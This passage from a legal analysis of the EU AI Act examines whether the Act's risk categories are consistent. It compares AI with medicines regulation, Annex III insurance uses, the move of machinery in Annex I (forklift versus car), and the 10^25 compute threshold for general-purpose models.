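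Another ground for treating AI models differently from drugs is that their safety tests are immature. A model that passes may still behave badly in an untested situation, and developers replace models far faster than drug companies replace drugs. Under prior authorisation, an applicant whose tests are inadequate is normally refused. Applying that rule strictly to AI could keep every advanced model off the market indefinitely, which would come close to the zero-risk standard that the Communication rejects. But providers assess their models with the same tests. If those tests are too poor for an agency to rely on, it is hard to see why a company with a financial stake should rely on them alone.

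The benefits of AI are a third possible ground for treating it differently. An agency can weigh a drug's benefits for patients with a particular disease, but would struggle to do so for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. The argument that a delay would hold up useful work in medicine, science and many other fields is weaker, because the EU requires approval for medicines even though people die when a good one is delayed.

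On balance, the comparison supports independent checks on providers' evidence more than it supports a full licensing system. Immature tests and the lack of a common measure make yes-or-no approval difficult, but they are poor reasons to leave the assessment mostly to the provider. A critic could still object to the choice of comparators. Offshore oil platforms can also cause severe harm, and Garnett and Parsons, in their review of EU precaution, rated the rules for them much less precautionary than those for GMOs. Compared with the rules for oil platforms, the AI Act's approach might seem less unusual.

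### How much risk is acceptable

Requiring approval for medicines but not for AI models does not prove that the EU tolerates more risk from AI. Comparing levels of protection as trade law does would require estimating the risk that remains under each set of rules. This is feasible for some hazards. For example, EU air-quality law sets binding limits on pollutants, which scientists can relate to illness.

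The AI Act sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not settle whether 2,000 wrongful refusals in 100,000 would be acceptable, or how to weigh them against illnesses caused by a pesticide. Article 9 does not cover general-purpose models as such, and even the probability of a possible catastrophe is in dispute.

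*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the EU's medical devices regulation, which defines it so that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The proposal left out this definition, so, read literally, it was stricter on AI than the regulation was on medical devices, an inconsistency with no obvious justification.

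Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the strict version would not work, because one can always add another safeguard. Their evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and the bodies that certify devices later reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's amendments, which required reasonable judgments about acceptable risk. The final Act includes the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" and calls for an "appropriate balance" in applying safeguards, but omits the proposed requirement that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable.

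Like the AI rules, medicines regulation sets no single numerical limit on risk. Regulators weigh each drug's benefits against its risks. The AI Act differs more in leaving much of the judgment to providers and to the bodies that write technical standards, although the Communication treats acceptable risk as a political choice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that either had the legitimacy to make that judgment. They cited Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. They allowed that Google might have been too cautious before, but objected that its motive was to keep up with OpenAI rather than to serve the public interest.

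### Which rule to change

Even if two rules are proven inconsistent, lawmakers still have to decide which one to change. They could remove the extra duties on Bank B's model or impose similar duties on Bank A's scorecard. They could require approval for the most capable AI models or decide that approval is too strict for some products that now need it.

The EU has resolved such differences both by extending the stricter rules and by relaxing them. The Commission proposed extending emissions trading to sectors first left out, while lawmakers relaxed the GMO rules for some gene-edited plants because they had evidence that the stricter rules added no safety. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models. For credit scoring, the answer depends on whether quick lending decisions justify 2,000 wrongful refusals. If they don't, Bank A's customers need as much protection as Bank B's.

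## Comparing AI systems with one another under the AI Act

Lawmakers can defend treating AI differently from an older technology by saying that AI is new. A similar argument from novelty helped the EU legislature in *Pillbox 38*, but novelty does not explain why one AI system faces stricter rules than another that is just as new. Comparisons between AI systems are therefore a harder test of whether the AI Act's distinctions follow the risk.

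### The text in force

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Lawmakers also moved machinery from one part of Annex I to the other, but did not change Annex III or the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

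Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still over-regulates high-risk systems. The first point is fair for the uses in Annex III, which mostly just got more time. The machinery move is a bigger change because it alters which law protects people from a faulty machine.

### Adding and removing high-risk uses

Article 7 contains its own consistency test. The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law from Parliament and the Council, but only if the use belongs to an area the annex already covers, such as employment or essential services. The use must also pose a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the high-risk systems already listed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*).

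The Commission compares AI systems using eleven criteria. It looks at the system's purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes and whether a human can override it. It considers any harm the system has already done, how severe future harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easy it would be to reverse. It asks whether those people can opt out and how vulnerable they are. It also considers the system's benefits and whether EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress.

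Motor insurance can serve as an illustration. Annex III lists AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for motor insurance. Yet EU law requires car owners to insure against injuring others, so a driver who cannot afford any premium on offer has to give up the car, and perhaps a job that depends on it. No EU law requires anyone to buy life insurance. It therefore seems harder to opt out of motor insurance than life insurance, even though only the latter is listed.

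Other criteria favour the motor insurers. Life and health insurers process medical data, which EU law specially protects, while motor insurers rely more on driving records and location. Losing health cover can leave someone without treatment. A pricing model that rewards careful driving may prevent accidents, which counts as a benefit. The record of harm could decide the comparison, for instance if studies found that a model overcharged careful drivers in districts where many immigrants live.

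Whether motor insurance passes the Article 7 test depends a good deal on the benchmark, because the article does not specify whether a new use must match the least risky use on the list or a typical one. Motor insurance plausibly passes when compared with life insurance, but it poses far less risk than AI that helps officials examine asylum applications, which Annex III also covers. The least risky listed use seems the better benchmark, because equal treatment requires a reason for treating two similar uses differently, and the existence of a much more dangerous third use is not a reason.

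To remove a use from the list, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. A life insurer therefore could not get its software off the list by showing that unlisted motor insurance software is just as risky. Under Article 7, the Commission can correct an inconsistency by adding a use but hardly ever by removing one, and it does not have to add anything. Article 7 therefore favours protection more than the Communication does, because the Communication's consistency principle counts against excessive rules as well as lax ones.

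### A forklift and a car

Annex I divides products into two groups. Section A, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, includes toys, lifts, recreational boats and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the Act's requirements as well as the product's own safety law. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains. Very little of the Act applies to them directly, and its requirements apply to them mainly when the Commission writes detailed rules under the law for that sector.

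Machinery was in Section A until July 2026 and is now in Section B. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker walks unexpectedly into its path, but the AI does not detect them and the forklift fails to brake. Many cars have a system that does the same job for pedestrians, so the two products are closely comparable.

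Machinery and cars are now in the same section, but their rules still differ. For machinery, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers that lawmakers have given it. These must reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act's. For cars, the Commission only has to take the technical requirements "into account" when it adopts relevant vehicle rules. It has no deadline and doesn't have to take into account incident reporting or the other duties on manufacturers.

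On paper, the forklift driver will therefore have better protection against faulty AI than the pedestrian. But a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each new type of car before selling it, while the makers of many machines certify their own products. If the approval tests include people who are half hidden or badly lit, the authority may catch a flaw that the Act's paperwork would only record. Approval is a good reason to regulate cars separately, but a weak reason to ask carmakers less about training data or incidents, because track tests can't reproduce every street and a trained system may fail in situations nobody tested.

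The EU institutions argued over Annex I for months. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had expected a deal on the Omnibus in late April 2026, but disagreement about the annex delayed it. Supporters of moving machinery wanted to end duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine. Other requirements in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation also overlapped. For example, both require a machine to record data, but they differ on what it must record.

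Ståhl and Romani object that the move leaves worker safeguards unsettled until 2028. In the meantime manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act, but standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The complaint about timing is overstated, because the Act's requirements for Section A products do not apply until 2 August 2028 either. Until then, the forklift driver is no worse off than a patient whose scanner contains AI. The driver would be worse off after that date if the Commission missed its deadline, or if Parliament or the Council blocked the delegated act, because the AI Act would then protect the patient while the driver had to rely on the ordinary machinery rules.

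For the products still in Section A, such as lifts, lawmakers chose the safer order of requiring equivalent protection before granting relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can be excused from particular requirements of the Act because the product's own law already gives equivalent or higher protection. Overall protection must not fall. Machinery, by contrast, left Section A with equivalent protection still to be written. Apart from overlap and the wish to simplify, the only reason the European Union gave for singling out machinery was its "specific nature". Overlap affects lifts and medical devices too, so lawmakers have yet to explain the difference in treatment.

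### Two models on either side of the compute threshold

The Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by computing power. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor is 6 because, for each parameter and token, training uses about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

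Suppose two developers train models of the same design on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 100 billion parameters, training takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.
- With 120 billion parameters, it takes 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 operations.

Only the larger model crosses the threshold. The smaller one would also cross it, with the same number of parameters, if its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

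It is hard to regard these as different situations. A fifth more parameters probably makes a modest difference to what a model can do, and better data could easily make the smaller model more capable. If the two are comparable, lawmakers need an objective justification for the threshold. They have a decent one, because any numerical threshold separates some models that differ only slightly, and developers can estimate compute before they have a model to test. This justifies having a threshold, but not choosing 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

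The Act allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a model above it must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that the model should not count as a systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the classification stands. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the top class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, with new evidence.

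If both procedures worked perfectly, the two models would end up in the same class, and the threshold would only determine who has to make the case. That still matters a great deal, because the larger model's developer must persuade the Commission. The smaller model's developer doesn't have to report anything, so the Commission may know little about that model. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and will probably need to if developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute.

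The Code of Practice allows a finer comparison between models within the top class. A company that has signed it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The reference is normally a model that has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with acceptable results. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on relevant capability tests. The company can then skip the independent external evaluation it would otherwise need for that risk.

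This is a good way to promote consistency. It compares models by what they can do rather than by how much computing went into them, and its benchmark is a case that has already been studied, as the Communication recommends. Its weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself. A company that missed a danger in the reference model may well miss it in every later model it compares with that one.

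### Whether the categories follow the risk

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, although its preamble says that rules should be tailored to the intensity of the risk. In an earlier version of his article, he acknowledged support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which generally gain from lighter rules. That is a reason to check his examples, but several of them are sound.

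The strongest objection to using Article 7 as a consistency test is the thin evidence behind the original Annex III list. Lawmakers set criteria for changing the list, but Ebers finds no document explaining how anyone used such criteria to choose its original entries, and the Commission itself conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Life insurance may be the right comparator for motor insurance, but if nobody showed that life insurance belonged on the list, its inclusion is a weak reason to add motor insurance.

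Ebers also says the compute threshold was based more on politics than on science, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The non-discrimination principle is meant to exclude motives like protecting local companies. A court would probably still uphold the threshold, since it applies to every developer and is somewhat related to capability.

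Other examples involve systems at the edges of the Act's categories. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall within Annex III because of where an employer or authority uses it, and the provider then has to document why it is not high-risk. Health software that does not legally count as a medical device, however, can escape the high-risk rules even if it gives patients dangerous advice. Both are cases of unequal treatment, but the second is more serious because it could harm patients, while the first only creates some paperwork for a provider. Ebers is less convincing when he counts self-driving cars among the dangerous applications that the Act leaves out, because other EU law requires approval for them.

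Ebers would prefer the law to look more closely at each system's risks and benefits. But simple categories have advantages that he understates. A small company that sells recruitment software can see from Annex III that the Act probably covers it, without paying anyone to estimate the probability of harm. Case-by-case classification would leave that estimate either to the provider, which profits from a low one, or to authorities that would have to examine a vast number of systems. Avoiding this justifies some imprecision in the categories, at least at the start. *Arcelor* allows lawmakers to begin with an imperfect selection if they review it, and Ebers himself thinks the Commission can fix much of the Act with guidelines and delegated acts.

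The defence then depends on the reviews. *Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to amend Annex III and the list of prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. It must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments where appropriate. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, which could supply the reasoning that Ebers found missing. Lawmakers have already added to the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a practice that spread after the original text was adopted.

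The 2028 report will have little data to draw on. When it is due, the requirements for Annex III uses will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI in products will start to apply that same day. The 2029 report will have somewhat better data. The AI Office's methodology covers Annex III, the prohibited practices and the transparency rules, but not the compute threshold or the division of products in Annex I. The Commission could examine both in its report on the whole Act, but Article 112 does not specifically require it to check whether the forklift driver and the pedestrian are equally well protected.
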